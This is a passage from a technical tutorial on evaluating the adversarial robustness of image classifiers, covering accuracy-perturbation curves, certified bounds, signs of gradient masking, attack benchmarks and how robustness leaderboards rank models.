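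No attack can find a distance below the true minimum, so a curve computed from an attack's distances lies on or above the true robust accuracy. More computation or additional attacks can lower this curve but never raise it, provided that the evaluator keeps the smallest distance found for each image. If one attack finds distances of 3 and 9 for two images and another finds 8 and 4, each leaves 50% accuracy at ε = 5. Taking the smaller distance for each image gives 3 and 4, so the accuracy at ε = 5 is zero. Scionis and colleagues call the curve from these per-image minimums the attack frontier.

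### The median and the area under the curve

For unbounded attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median distance as the most useful single number. The curve gives both. In the ten-image example, the median is 4, halfway between the fifth and sixth distances, and accuracy at a budget of 4 is 50%.

The median distance and the accuracy at a reference budget can both be read from the same curve. Dong and colleagues report both for the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10. A model trained with Mądry's method had a median distance of 0.030 (7.7 levels) and an accuracy of 48.3% at 8 levels. The TRADES model had a median of 0.037 (9.4 levels) and an accuracy of 56.8% at 8 levels. Accuracy is 50% at the median distance, so the median must be below 8 levels for the first model and above 8 for the second.

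The mean distance equals the area under the full curve. Each image adds 1/N to the height of the curve from ε = 0 up to its own distance dᵢ, so it contributes a strip of area dᵢ/N. Adding up the strips gives

∫₀^∞ ρ(ε) dε = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)/N.

The ten distances add up to 59.5, so the mean is 5.95 levels. Measuring the staircase from left to right gives the same result:

| From | To | Accuracy | Area |
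|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 70% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 3 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 5 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 7 | 40% | 0.80 |
| 7 | 9 | 30% | 0.60 |
| 9 | 12 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 12 | 20 | 10% | 0.80 |
| Total | | | 5.95 |

A few very robust images can dominate the mean. If the last distance were 40 instead of 20, the area would rise to 7.95, while the median and every accuracy in the earlier table would stay the same. The mean is also undefined if the attack never succeeds on some image, but the median is still defined as long as this happens to fewer than half of the images.

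Stopping the integral at a fixed budget E avoids both problems. The area up to E is the mean of the distances, with any distance above E replaced by E. For the ten images, it is 4.25 up to ε = 8 and 5.55 up to ε = 16. Joining only the five points of the sweep with straight lines gives 5.8 up to ε = 16, which is a little high because the real curve drops early in some of the gaps between points.

In *Optimal Transport As a Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch call this measure the Area Under the Accuracy Curve and use it to quantify robustness over a wide range of perturbation sizes. Scionis and colleagues use it to judge attacks on a given model, where a smaller area means a stronger attack. They stop the integral at the budget where the attack frontier reaches zero. A later section discusses questions about ranking models by area.

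### What each route costs

Scionis's team measures compute in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. A PGD step takes one of each, so a 20-step attack uses about 40 queries per image. The table compares the routes by query count, using the grid of 12 budgets for the first two.

| Route | Queries per image | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at all 12 budgets, 20 steps | 480 | 12 points and a raw curve |
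| Binary search over the same 12 budgets | up to 160 | The same 12 points if success grows with ε |
| Binary search from 0 to 32 levels, to within a quarter of a level | 280 | Nearly the whole curve up to 32 levels |
| One minimum-norm attack, 500 steps | 1,000 | The whole curve |
| Scionis and colleagues' sets of minimum-norm attacks | 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 | The whole curve, with several attacks |
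| AutoAttack at one ε (ℓ∞) | 192 to 6,691 | One point |

With 100 steps instead of 20, the first three figures rise to 2,400, 800 and 1,400. Skipping images that the attack has already flipped reduces the computation. In a sweep of the ten images over 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, the evaluator would run 23 attacks instead of 36, but could not draw the raw curve.

The number of queries AutoAttack uses varies so much because it stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds. Among the models that Scionis and colleagues held back for testing, it used 192 queries per image on a model with 0% accuracy and 6,691 on one with 67.8%, or about 96 more for each percentage point. If the same relation holds at other budgets, running AutoAttack at 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels on a model with the ten-image curve would take about 15,000 queries per image in total. The largest set of minimum-norm attacks uses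 fewer queries and yields the whole curve.

Minimum-norm attacks lost little at the reference budget, even though they aren't designed for it. At the ℓ∞ reference budgets, the 12,000-query set left accuracy an average of 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack did on the 13 held-out models. Under ℓ2 it left accuracy 1.5 points lower on average, and on one ImageNet model it cut accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. However, these sets contain only gradient-based white-box attacks, and Scionis's team warns that they don't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients.

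For an ordinary model, minimum-norm attacks produce a detailed curve with the least computation. The full sweep is worth the extra computation when the evaluator has to adapt a fixed-budget attack to an unusual defence, or does not yet trust the attack.

### Certified accuracy curves

All the curves so far are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Certification methods supply a lower bound. For each image that the classifier gets right, such a method proves that no perturbation up to some size rᵢ, the certified radius, can change the label. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and whose certified radius is at least ε. It follows that, at every ε,

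certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy.

Suppose a method certifies the nine correct images in the example at radii of 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6 levels, listed in the same order as their distances. Each radius is below the distance the attack found for that image. If one were larger, either the proof or the attack would contain an error.

| ε (levels) | Proven safe | Proven vulnerable | Undecided | Robust accuracy lies between |
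|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% and 90% |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% and 60% |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% and 50% |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0% and 30% |
| 16 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0% and 10% |

The gap between the two curves is the share of undecided images. A stronger attack can narrow it by lowering the upper curve, and a better proof can narrow it by raising the lower one. The true mean distance likewise lies between the areas under the two curves, which here are 2.05 and 5.95 levels.

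The certified and attack curves bracket the true robust accuracy only if both use the same model, images and norm. In randomised smoothing, the proof applies to the vote over many noisy copies of an image, so an attack on the underlying network without the noise and the vote tests a different classifier.

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the best certification methods could prove a small amount of robustness even on ImageNet, but that the best uncertified defences often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude higher. Most certification methods of the time also needed a network designed for them, which could reduce accuracy. Of the CIFAR-10 models that Dong and colleagues tested, the one with the lowest clean accuracy came from a certified training method aimed at perturbations of 2/255. Carlini and colleagues add that such proofs usually cover only the images in the test set.

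### Earlier versions of the curve

Researchers have introduced this curve several times under different names. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues plotted evasion against the number of added keywords. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) generalises the idea into a framework for estimating, during a classifier's design, how much potential attacks would degrade its performance. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call the curve a security evaluation curve. They illustrate it with two hypothetical classifiers, where the one with higher clean accuracy is less robust as the attack grows stronger.

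*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) plots error instead of accuracy, so its robustness curve rises with ε and equals 1 − ρ(ε). For the ten images, this curve would start at 10% and reach 50% at 4 levels. The paper also defines a margin curve, which always starts at zero and counts every image whose predicted label can change within ε, whether or not the original prediction was right.

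Göpfert and colleagues were mainly interested in how the curve depends on the norm. For a linear classifier, they proved that changing the norm only stretches or compresses the ε axis. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, image B from the first section is 0.06 from the decision boundary in ℓ∞, 0.11 in ℓ2 and 0.15 in ℓ1, and the other images' distances have the same ratios. When the boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape. They placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. The ℓ2 curve jumped from zero to one at a single ε, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves climbed in several steps.

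They left estimating such curves for deep networks to future work. Risse and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later released a Python module that computes robustness curves for models built in TensorFlow, PyTorch or JAX.

The name used here comes from Šircelj and Skočaj's *Accuracy-Perturbation Curves for Evaluation of Adversarial Attack and Defence Methods* (2020). They objected that earlier comparisons of attacks ignored perturbation size, which favours whichever attack makes larger changes. They ran four attacks, including FGSM and DeepFool, on several small classifiers, adjusting each attack's settings to produce perturbations of many sizes. Their curves show relative accuracy, which is presumably accuracy divided by accuracy on unperturbed images. On that scale, the ten-image example would be at 56% rather than 50% at ε = 4.

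Varying the settings produces a scatter of points instead of a single line, so Šircelj and Skočaj draw a boundary along the bottom of the scatter and treat it as the worst case.

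## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

If accuracy stays high as ε grows, the model may be robust or the attack may have failed. A single accuracy figure isn't enough to tell which, but the shape of the accuracy-perturbation curve often is, because a working attack cannot produce certain shapes.

### How a model can hide its mistakes

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so they fail when the gradient is zero or points in a useless direction. A model that causes this has gradient masking, but it may be no harder to fool. For example, multiplying the score of the linear classifier from the first section by 1,000 doesn't change the score's sign. The classifier gives every possible image the same label as before, so its robust accuracy at every ε is unchanged.

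The gradient changes greatly, however. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. For a positive image with score s, that probability is 1/(1 + eˢ). Image B's score of 0.3 gives 43%. A score of 300 gives about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. FGSM then multiplies ε by the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the original image. PGD also returns the original image if it starts there.

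| Accuracy under FGSM or PGD | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Score multiplied by 1,000 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke, probably relied on much the same effect.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that results from the design of a defence. Some defences contain an operation without a usable derivative. Others add randomness, so each gradient is a noisy sample. Others run the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

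The team examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Once the team worked around the faulty gradients, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven, not counting any adversarial training added on top. The seventh kept 55%. The other two of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training.

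### Results that a working attack cannot give

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues recommend similar checks for every evaluation. Each check compares the measured result with the result a perfect attack would give.

The simplest sign of a failed attack is accuracy that rises with ε. Robust accuracy cannot rise, because each ε-ball contains the smaller ones, but adversarial accuracy can if the attack searches the larger ball less effectively. With random starting points, a rise of a few images in 10,000 may be chance, but a rise of several percentage points means that the attack is failing on images for which a successful perturbation exists.

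A plateau is weaker evidence of a failed attack, because robust accuracy can stay level for a while even when the attack works. In the ten-image example from the previous section, the curve is flat between 12 and 20 levels because no image has a distance in that range. With thousands of test images, such long gaps are unlikely. If the curve stays level from the reference budget until the images are unrecognisable, the attack has almost certainly failed.

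Accuracy at very large ε is the easiest result to judge because the evaluator knows its limits in advance. It should be no higher than the share of the largest class at ε = 0.5, and it should be zero at ε = 1 unless the model ignores its input. This check also catches the mistake of applying ε to standardised inputs. A nominal budget of 1 is then only about 0.23 on the original scale, and accuracy may still be well above zero.

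Another sign of a failed attack is that a one-step attack beats an iterative one. A single PGD step of size ε, taken from the original image, is FGSM, so a well-tuned iterative attack should do at least as well. If it does worse over a whole test set, it is probably getting stuck at a local maximum of the loss. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the success rate against the number of steps, and plotting the loss during the attack on a single image. If the loss does not improve at nearly every step, a smaller step size may help.

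The last comparison is with attacks that do not use gradients. An attacker who knows everything about a model can do whatever a less informed attacker can, so a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. Even random sampling can expose masking. With the multiplied score, PGD never fools the classifier on image B at ε = 0.1, but about one in 38 random perturbations does. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random samples within the ε-ball. Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images, with the search starting far from the image and moving closer after each success.

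Random sampling is much less effective on real images, because a useful perturbation usually has to change thousands of values in a coordinated way. If it finds no adversarial example, that is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

### Two early sweeps

Kurakin and colleagues ran their 2016 ImageNet sweep before these checks were common, and two of its curves would have failed them. Under FGSM, accuracy stayed nearly level up to ε = 32 and neared zero only at ε = 128. The basic iterative method stopped improving beyond ε = 48, and FGSM then became the stronger attack because it destroyed the images.

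The network, an Inception v3, had no defence, so nobody had designed it to mask its gradients. A third attack in the same sweep moved each image in small steps towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. It made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small perturbation budgets, which showed that the plateau under the iterative attack came from a limitation of that attack.

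*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives exact figures for Inception v3 networks with and without adversarial training. The table shows accuracy in per cent and ε in levels. "Least likely" means an attack towards the least likely class.

| Training | Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Basic iterative | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
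| Ordinary | Iterative, least likely | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| One-step, least likely | One-step, least likely | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |
| One-step, least likely | Basic iterative | 77.4 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |
| One-step, least likely | Iterative, least likely | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| FGSM | FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |

On the ordinary network at 16 levels, the untargeted basic iterative method left 25.9% accuracy and the targeted least-likely attack left 0.7%. Robust accuracy was therefore at most 0.7%, and the basic iterative method had missed adversarial examples for at least a quarter of all images. Many untargeted attacks lower the network's confidence in the right answer, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in a wrong one. A targeted attack can therefore do better in practice, even though an untargeted attack is easier in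 theory because any wrong label will do. Carlini and colleagues advise trying both for this reason.

The network trained on one-step attacks looked almost immune to them, with an accuracy of 72% to 73.4% at every budget. The iterative version of the same attack reduced its accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 16 levels. Testing this network only with the attack used in training would have overstated its robust accuracy at that budget by at least 70 points.

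In the last row, the attack improved the network's accuracy by up to 12.1 points, an effect Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and its single step changes the image so predictably that the network can learn to recognise the label from the change. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack or one that did not use the true label.

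At ε = 8, newly correct images outnumbered flipped ones by 6,050, or 12.1% of the 50,000 test images. FGSM therefore corrected more than half of the roughly 11,700 images the network had misclassified. If the evaluator had skipped those images and counted them as errors, accuracy under attack would have been between 65.3% and 76.6%. The curve would have looked normal, and the network would have seemed very robust.

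The team also found label leaking in an MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. At ε = 0.3, the classifier got 79 of the 10,000 test digits right when the attack used the true label but wrong when it didn't. These were too few to raise adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaking.

### AI-Guardian

Impossible curves still appeared in published work years later. A 2023 paper at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, claimed 98% robustness for a defence called AI-Guardian. Carlini (2023) chose to test the defence in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, partly because the published evaluation made it look obviously insecure.

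In one paper's MNIST results, the success rate of a PGD variant fell from 20% at ε = 0.75 to under 10% at ε = 1.0. Carlini found several such reversals in every plot of the same figure. The paper also claimed that attacks stayed below 30% success at ε = 2.0, twice the width of the pixel range. No pixel can change by more than 1, so a budget of 1.0 already allows every possible image and 2.0 adds none.

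Even at 0.75, the reported success rate was far too low. An attack with that budget can turn every digit into the same grey image, and the most common digit makes up only about 11% of the MNIST test set. If any wrong label counts as a success, this attack would succeed about 89% of the time without using any information about the model.

Another claim was that attackers who could replace the central 90% of an image succeeded less than 15% of the time. Carlini calls this exceptionally unlikely, though not impossible, because the model would have to classify images by their borders alone.

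He then attacked the models that AI-Guardian's designers had released, at ε = 0.25, the budget of the original evaluation. Accuracy fell to 0%, although the introduction to his paper gives the figure as 8%. The designers acknowledged that his attack works. An MNIST model could have 98% accuracy at 0.25, so a reader who saw only that budget would have had less reason for doubt. The problem was visible at much larger budgets, even though nobody needs a model to be robust to them.

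### Defences that pass the checks

A failed check shows that something is wrong with the evaluation, but an inadequate attack can still pass every check. Its success rate can rise with ε, exceed that of FGSM and reach 100% at a large budget, yet the attack can still miss adversarial examples for many images at the reference budget. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect that completely ineffective defences could satisfy all of it.

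In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that many papers still treated the absence of the five signs as proof. Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns the noise's strength during training. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs, and Popovic's team relied on that report.

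The team trained networks with and without the noise and attacked them using ten-step PGD with five restarts. They then repeated the attack, averaging the gradient over several noise samples at each step. The table gives results for one version of the defence at a perturbation size of 4/255, with 25 samples for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S, an image transformer. All these networks also had adversarial training.

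| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 without noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
| ResNet-50 with noise | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S without noise | 65.04% | 27.24% | not needed |
| DeiT-S with noise | 68.77% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to make ResNet-50 almost ten points more robust. PGD with averaged gradients showed that the noisy network's accuracy was at least six points below the plain network's measured accuracy. Under this attack, the noisy network did worse than the plain one in all 16 combinations of network, budget and type of noise tested.

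Averaging gradient samples makes PGD more likely to move a pixel the right way. Suppose a pixel's true gradient is 1 and the noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5. A single sample has the right sign 58% of the time, so PGD moves the pixel the wrong way at 42% of its steps. Averaging 25 samples reduces the error's standard deviation to 1, and the sign is right 84% of the time.

All five signs can be absent when this happens. Noisy gradients still contain some information, so ten steps work better than one and accuracy falls as ε grows, but the attack is weaker than it could be. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding attacks with averaged gradients to the checks, but warn that even these may not detect every case.

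Gradients can also mislead an attack on a model that contains no randomness. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, studied attacks on the margin, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. The attack succeeds when the margin is above zero. It can raise the margin by raising the wrong-class score or by lowering the true-class score. When these require opposite changes to the image, the attack follows whichever score changes faster and may get stuck before it succeeds.

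This example uses an invented model with two classes and one input, x. The original image is at x = 0, the perturbation budget is 2, and the scores vary linearly between the points in the table.

| x | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong class | 7 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Margin | 1.5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −2.5 |

At x = 0, moving right lowers the true score three times as fast as it lowers the wrong one, so the margin rises. The attack moves right until x = 0.5, where the margin peaks at −1, and stays there. The model still gives the correct answer. An attack aimed only at raising the wrong-class score would move left to x = −2 and succeed.

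FGSM does no better than the iterative attack in this example, because its single step lands at x = 2. Random sampling would find the misclassified region quickly, since the region covers an eighth of the allowed range. But if each of 20 pixels had to land in such a region at the same time, only about one random sample in 10¹⁸ would succeed.

Ma and colleagues tested 17 defences based on adversarial training. They first attacked the two scores separately, then the full margin. For six of the defences, this lowered accuracy by over two points more than the best existing single attack did. They identify label smoothing, a training method that discourages very confident predictions, as a major cause of this gap. Two points is a small error compared with AI-Guardian's, but it can change the order of models in a ranking.

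The team also suggests a simple test: run PGD on each score separately and compare the results with those for the full margin. On four of the defences, raising the wrong-class score alone fooled the model more often than attacking the margin, but this did not happen on a network with standard adversarial training.

### Strengthening the attack

Since the checks can miss a weak attack, the evaluator also has to make the attack as strong as possible. The easiest change is to run more steps. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. They add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and mention a case that needed a million.

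More steps do not help an attack that is stuck at a peak, so the evaluator should also restart it from random points. In the invented one-input model, an attack that starts anywhere left of −0.5 moves left and succeeds. This region is 37.5% of the allowed range, so one random start fails 62.5% of the time. Five starts all fail 9.5% of the time, and ten all fail 0.9% of the time. According to Carlini and colleagues, earlier work found that using at least ten starting points was effective.

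Changing the loss can help when restarts do not. If the linear classifier's score is multiplied by 1,000, the cross-entropy gradient for images A, B and C is zero wherever the classifier is confidently right, so most random starts do not move. Using the margin as the loss gives a usable gradient everywhere, because the margin depends directly on the scores rather than on probabilities.

AutoAttack combines several of these remedies. As Ma and colleagues describe it, the set contains four attacks:

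- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD adjusts its own step size.
- Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves this loss unchanged.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and needs no gradient.

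AutoAttack's attacks need no tuning for each model, so different evaluators can run the same test, but this also limits what the test can establish about a new defence. Carlini and colleagues argue that existing attacks with default settings may fail against a defence they were not designed for, and that the evaluator should ask why the defence might stop them and adapt them. For a network with internal noise, that would mean averaging the gradients over several random draws of the noise.

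Some tests help locate a fault. If a defence uses randomness, the evaluator can fix the random values and confirm that the attack then succeeds. The evaluator can also remove the parts meant to provide robustness and attack what remains. If the attack still fails, something other than the defence is probably blocking it. The evaluator can also try a transfer attack from a similar model without the defence, whose gradients are likely to be usable.

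### The worst result for each image

Different attacks often succeed on different images, so an evaluator who runs several should combine them image by image. Let cₐ(i) be 1 if the model classifies image i correctly under attack a, and 0 if it does not. The combined accuracy is

(1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ cₐ(i).

The lowest accuracy from any single attack is found by averaging over inputs for each attack and then taking the minimum. It can never be lower than the combined accuracy, which counts an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Carlini and colleagues say that the two are often very close in practice, but in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, combining nine attacks lowered accuracy by another eight points.

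Results for each image can also reveal masking that does not show in the totals. Suppose PGD, a white-box attack, flips 500 of 1,000 images and a black-box attack flips only 300, as expected. If PGD failed on 60 of those 300, accuracy under the two attacks combined is six points lower than under PGD alone, and PGD is not working properly on those 60 images. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such images in a sound evaluation and advise checking what they have in common.

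*AttackBench*, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, used the same idea to score attacks. It tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, drawn from six software libraries and the attacks' original code, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each implementation could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each model, the team combined all the attacks' results into an attack frontier, the curve of per-image minimums from the previous section.

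An attack's local optimality depends on how close its own curve comes to the frontier:

local optimality = (A₀ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A₀ε₀ − area under the frontier).

Here A₀ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. An attack that finds the smallest perturbation for every input scores 1, and one that finds nothing up to ε₀ scores 0. The global score is the attack's average score over all models.

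Suppose the known distances in the ten-image example form the frontier. Then A₀ε₀ is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the area under the frontier is 5.95. If another attack finds the same distances, except that it fails at every size up to 20 levels on the images with distances 9 and 12, the area under its curve is 7.85. Its local optimality is (18 − 7.85)/(18 − 5.95), or 84%.

With ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10, the best version of Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and the best basic iterative method 94.6%, while the weakest versions of FGSM and DeepFool scored 62.9% and 46.8%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so each missed some of the smallest known perturbations. The lowest ℓ∞ score was 32%, for the Foolbox implementation of an attack labelled BB, presumably the one by Brendel and colleagues. Even with no limit on ε, it fooled the models on only 42.9% of images. Success with no limit should be 100%, so this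 is one of the warning signs, and here it indicates a problem with the attack.

Versions of the same attack could also differ widely:

| Auto-PGD on | Norm | Better version | Worse version | Main difference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART library) | One start or five |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original code) | Loss function |
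| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 97.0% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) | Loss function |

The better ImageNet versions used the difference of logits ratio, and the worse ones used cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the extra restarts hurt because they used up the limited number of passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. They would probably hurt less without that limit. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

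*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the project, urges practitioners to audit an attack's implementation before using it. One way is to attack a model that other researchers have already broken and confirm that the attack reproduces the published result.

Even AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy. On one ImageNet model, the minimum-norm attacks of Scionis and colleagues lowered accuracy almost five points further than AutoAttack did under ℓ2, although AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average under ℓ∞. Running both and keeping the worst result for each image gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at least as tight as either alone. On a model with masked gradients, however, the combined result may depend largely on AutoAttack's Square Attack, because the minimum-norm attacks all need gradients.

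## Comparing models over a range of budgets

An evaluator with a reliable attack can compare two models by plotting their accuracy-perturbation curves together. The comparison is easy if one curve lies above the other at every ε, but harder if the models have different clean accuracies or their curves cross.

### Unequal clean accuracy

Suppose that an attack with the same budget lowers model A's accuracy from 95% to 55% and model B's from 85% to 55%, and that images misclassified before the attack stay misclassified.

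| Measure | Model A | Model B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 85% | How often is the model right when nobody attacks? |
| Adversarial accuracy | 55% | 55% | How often is it right when someone attacks every image? |
| Drop in accuracy | 40 points | 30 points | How much accuracy does the attack cost? |
| Attack success rate | 42.1% | 35.3% | How often does the attack overturn a right answer? |

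Models A and B tie at 55% adversarial accuracy, but B has a smaller drop and a lower attack success rate, so its right answers are harder to overturn. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, chose success rate to compare black-box attacks on ImageNet defences. They argue that robust accuracy depends as much on a model's initial accuracy as on its intrinsic robustness. This is a good reason to use success rate when a researcher wants to know whether a training method makes right answers harder to overturn.

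However, the formula in *RobustBlack* divides the number of images whose label changes by the number of all images, including those the model misclassified before the attack. A's rate is then between 40% and 45% and B's is between 30% and 45%, depending on how many wrong answers change to other wrong answers. If all of them do, both rates are 45%, which is 100% minus the models' adversarial accuracy, and the measure no longer distinguishes the two models.

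The case against success rate is that it ignores clean errors. If someone attacks a share q of the images, a model's overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × adversarial accuracy.

For A this is 95 − 40q per cent, and for B it is 85 − 30q. A is ahead for every q below 1 and the two tie at q = 1, so B has no advantage for someone who only wants correct answers. The classifier that always answers "cat" has an accuracy drop and an attack success rate of zero, so it beats B on both measures.

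### The current leaderboard

The same conflict appears among real models. In April 2026, RobustBench listed 99 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, ranked by their lowest accuracy under any recorded attack. The table gives the top six and four others, with the drop and success rate calculated from the two accuracies. The budget is 8/255, except for TRADES, which has 0.031. WideResNets are a family of wide image networks, and the synthetic images are computer-generated and were added to the training data.

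| Rank | Model | Clean | Adversarial | Drop (points) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 | 21.3% |
| 2 | The top model with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 73.10% | 20.50 | 21.9% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8, 300 million synthetic images | 93.11% | 71.59% | 21.52 | 23.1% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% | 22.20 | 23.8% |
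| 5 | WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.56 | 24.2% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS, an ensemble of two networks | 95.19% | 69.71% | 25.48 | 26.8% |
| 67 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 31.84 | 37.5% |
| 79 | Mądry's adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10 | 49.5% |
| 92 | Five-layer network with provable robustness | 44.73% | 32.64% | 12.09 | 27.0% |
| 99 | Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.78 | 100% |

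The five-layer network ranks 92nd by adversarial accuracy, but it would rank about 11th by attack success rate and first by the drop in accuracy. It gets more than half of the clean images wrong, which leaves the attack few correct answers to change and means few people would want to use the model. Its measured adversarial accuracy of 32.64% is reliable, because its designers can prove that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24%.

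Whether the fifth- or sixth-place model is better depends on how often attacks occur. MixedNUTS is 1.94 points more accurate on clean images and 0.98 points less accurate under attack. By the formula above, it classifies more images correctly overall unless attacks affect more than about two thirds of them.

The second-place model shows how much a ranking depends on the attack. It is the leading network with an operation, MeanSparse, added after training. AutoAttack alone left it with 75.28% accuracy, which would have put it first. An attack that used an approximate gradient for the added operation lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy. The same kind of attack lowered another MeanSparse model's accuracy by more than three percentage points.

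Training data also matters. Two entries from the same 2020 paper both use a WideResNet-70-16. The one trained with extra data reached 65.87% adversarial accuracy, and the other reached 57.14%. Someone comparing two training methods should therefore use models with the same architecture and data, because a difference of about nine points may have nothing to do with the method.

None of the listed models dates from 2025 or 2026. Progress on this benchmark may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting to it.

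Scionis and colleagues published more recent ImageNet measurements in July 2026. They ran AutoAttack at 4/255 against ten models, using 1,000 images for each. The best four, one by Rodriguez-Munoz and three by Singh, had adversarial accuracies of 53.9%, 53.8%, 53.0% and 51.3%, and the weakest had 27.7%.

### Why curves cross

One model may get many images right by small margins, while another gets fewer right by large margins. The first model's accuracy curve then starts higher and falls sooner, so the two curves cross.

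Göpfert and colleagues illustrate this with two linear classifiers from earlier work. Each example has a true label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals the label with probability p and the opposite label otherwise. Each weak feature equals the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One classifier averages the weak features, and the other uses only the strong feature.

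Take d = 100, η = 0.3 and p = 0.9. Averaging 100 weak features reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.1, so the average is usually close to 0.3 for a positive example and has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack can move every feature by ε in the harmful direction, which also moves the average by ε. The averaging classifier's accuracy is therefore

Φ((0.3 − ε)/0.1),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The other classifier's feature is always exactly 1 away from the boundary, so its accuracy stays at 90% until ε reaches 1.

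| ε (ℓ∞) | Averaging classifier | Single-feature classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 50.0% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 0.0% | 0% |

The curves cross at about ε = 0.17. At ε = 0.6, or 2η, the attack makes the weak features of a typical positive example look like those of a typical negative one.

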